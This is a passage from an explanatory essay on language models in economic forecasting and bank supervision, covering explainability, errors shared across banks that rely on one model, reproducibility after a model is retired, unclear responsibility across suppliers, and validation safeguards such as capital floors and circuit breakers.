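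Many banks could not meet such a standard. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The firms' most common explanation methods, including SHAP, measure which inputs matter most. SHAP scores can be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes.

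Supervisors can ask for more useful evidence than a score. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, examined how an application behaved under different conditions when a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors or the regulator. An economist with black-box access can provide that kind of evidence by changing facts in the prompt.

These rules apply to the firms that central banks and other authorities supervise. They don't require a central bank to explain its own forecasts in the same way, even if its economists use the same language model as the banks it supervises.

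### Errors shared by many forecasters

If many institutions use one model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 5 percent chance of badly underestimating inflation in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five do so in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten take their forecast from one model, the chance is 1 in 20. Each bank's own error rate is 5 percent in both cases, so a bank can't discover the problem by validating its own forecasts.

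The US guidance advises banks to consider the aggregate risk that arises when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods. But a bank can only do this for its own models. Someone would have to collect information from many banks to find out how many depend on the same supplier.

There is good evidence that language models can share forecasting errors. All four models in LiveMacroEval, which came from three companies, missed the jump in retail sales in March 2026, so switching between these companies would not have helped. It is still disputed whether such errors could destabilise the financial system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say only that poor explainability could add to systemic risk. Human forecasters' errors already overlap because they read the same news and follow each other's estimates, so the relevant question is how much language models would increase that overlap.

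### Results that nobody can repeat

A forecaster who has to defend an old result may find that the provider has retired the model that produced it. A newer version can give noticeably different results, as it did for job-exposure scores. Existing rules preserve audit records but not the model itself, so a future economist could read what the auditor concluded but could not query the model. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and California requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years.

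Banks usually have to follow set procedures when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change for AI. A bank could watch for unannounced changes to a vendor's model by repeating a fixed set of test prompts. If an update changed the answers to 3 percent of all such prompts, the probability that a set of 50 would include at least one changed answer is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. For a set of 200, it is above 99 percent. The bank would first have to measure how often answers vary without an update, or it could mistake variation from random sampling for one.

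An economist can avoid most of this by using a model with published weights and keeping a copy of the weights and the software. With a commercial model, she can save the prompts, all the replies and the exact version name. Others can then check her analysis of the replies, but not whether the model would give them again.

### Who is responsible

Neumann and Singh argue that responsibility becomes unclear when several organisations each control part of a system. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open model writes a reply based on a crisis plan. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though each part may have worked as its supplier intended.

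A bank's forecast could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a data company builds a forecasting service on a commercial model and instructs it to prefer official statistics. The model's search tool finds an outdated release, the bank's analyst asks only for a number, and the forecast is too low. The model's developer never saw the question, the data company can't inspect the weights, and the analyst doesn't know about the instruction. Finding the cause would require rerunning the request, changing one part at a time, and none of the three controls all the parts. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to examine how components interact, not just the model or the finished product.

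Their example is invented. In the Deloitte case, responsibility was clearer than the cause, since the firm had signed the contract and refunded part of its fee. A contract can determine who pays without anyone having to explain the model. American Banker cites a finding that the number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence of a responsibility gap, because few people used such systems in 2021, so almost any later number would look like a huge increase.

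### Validation instead of explanation

Some researchers and regulators think that testing a model and holding someone accountable for it matter more than explaining it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that bank supervisors accept models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, banks would have to test regularly whether the model's results are stable, keep people in charge of decisions, and be ready to quickly stop using the model.

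One proposal is to set a stricter minimum capital requirement for banks that use AI models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Suppose the standard method gives a requirement of €100 million and an AI model gives €60 million. With a floor of 80 percent of the standard requirement, the bank would have to hold €80 million. The floor limits the damage from an error in the model even if nobody finds the cause.

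This is a sensible approach to forecasts, which people can eventually check against outcomes. But on the evidence so far, language models would not clearly qualify for the exception, since the best of them only tied with professional forecasters in the main LiveMacroEval test. Newer models may do better, but proving it would require a long record of live forecasts. *Managing explanations* also cites a Canadian report that questions whether complex models always predict better than interpretable ones.

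Safeguards also depend on some knowledge of what makes a model fail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which automatically stop the use of a model in extreme conditions. A breaker triggered by jumps in oil prices could have protected a user of Qwen3-80B in March 2026, but she would have thought to set one up only after testing the model with an invented shock.

Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information, and that accountability also requires somebody else to act on it. A supervisor can order a bank to stop using a model, and a client can demand a refund, but a reader of a free inflation forecast can do little except ignore later forecasts.

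Validation is least sufficient for people directly affected by a decision. An applicant refused a mortgage learns little from hearing that the bank's model is right 95 percent of the time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest telling such people what would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if their debt had been 15 percent lower. If the bank uses a language model, it should confirm such a statement with a counterfactual test rather than rely on the model's own explanation.
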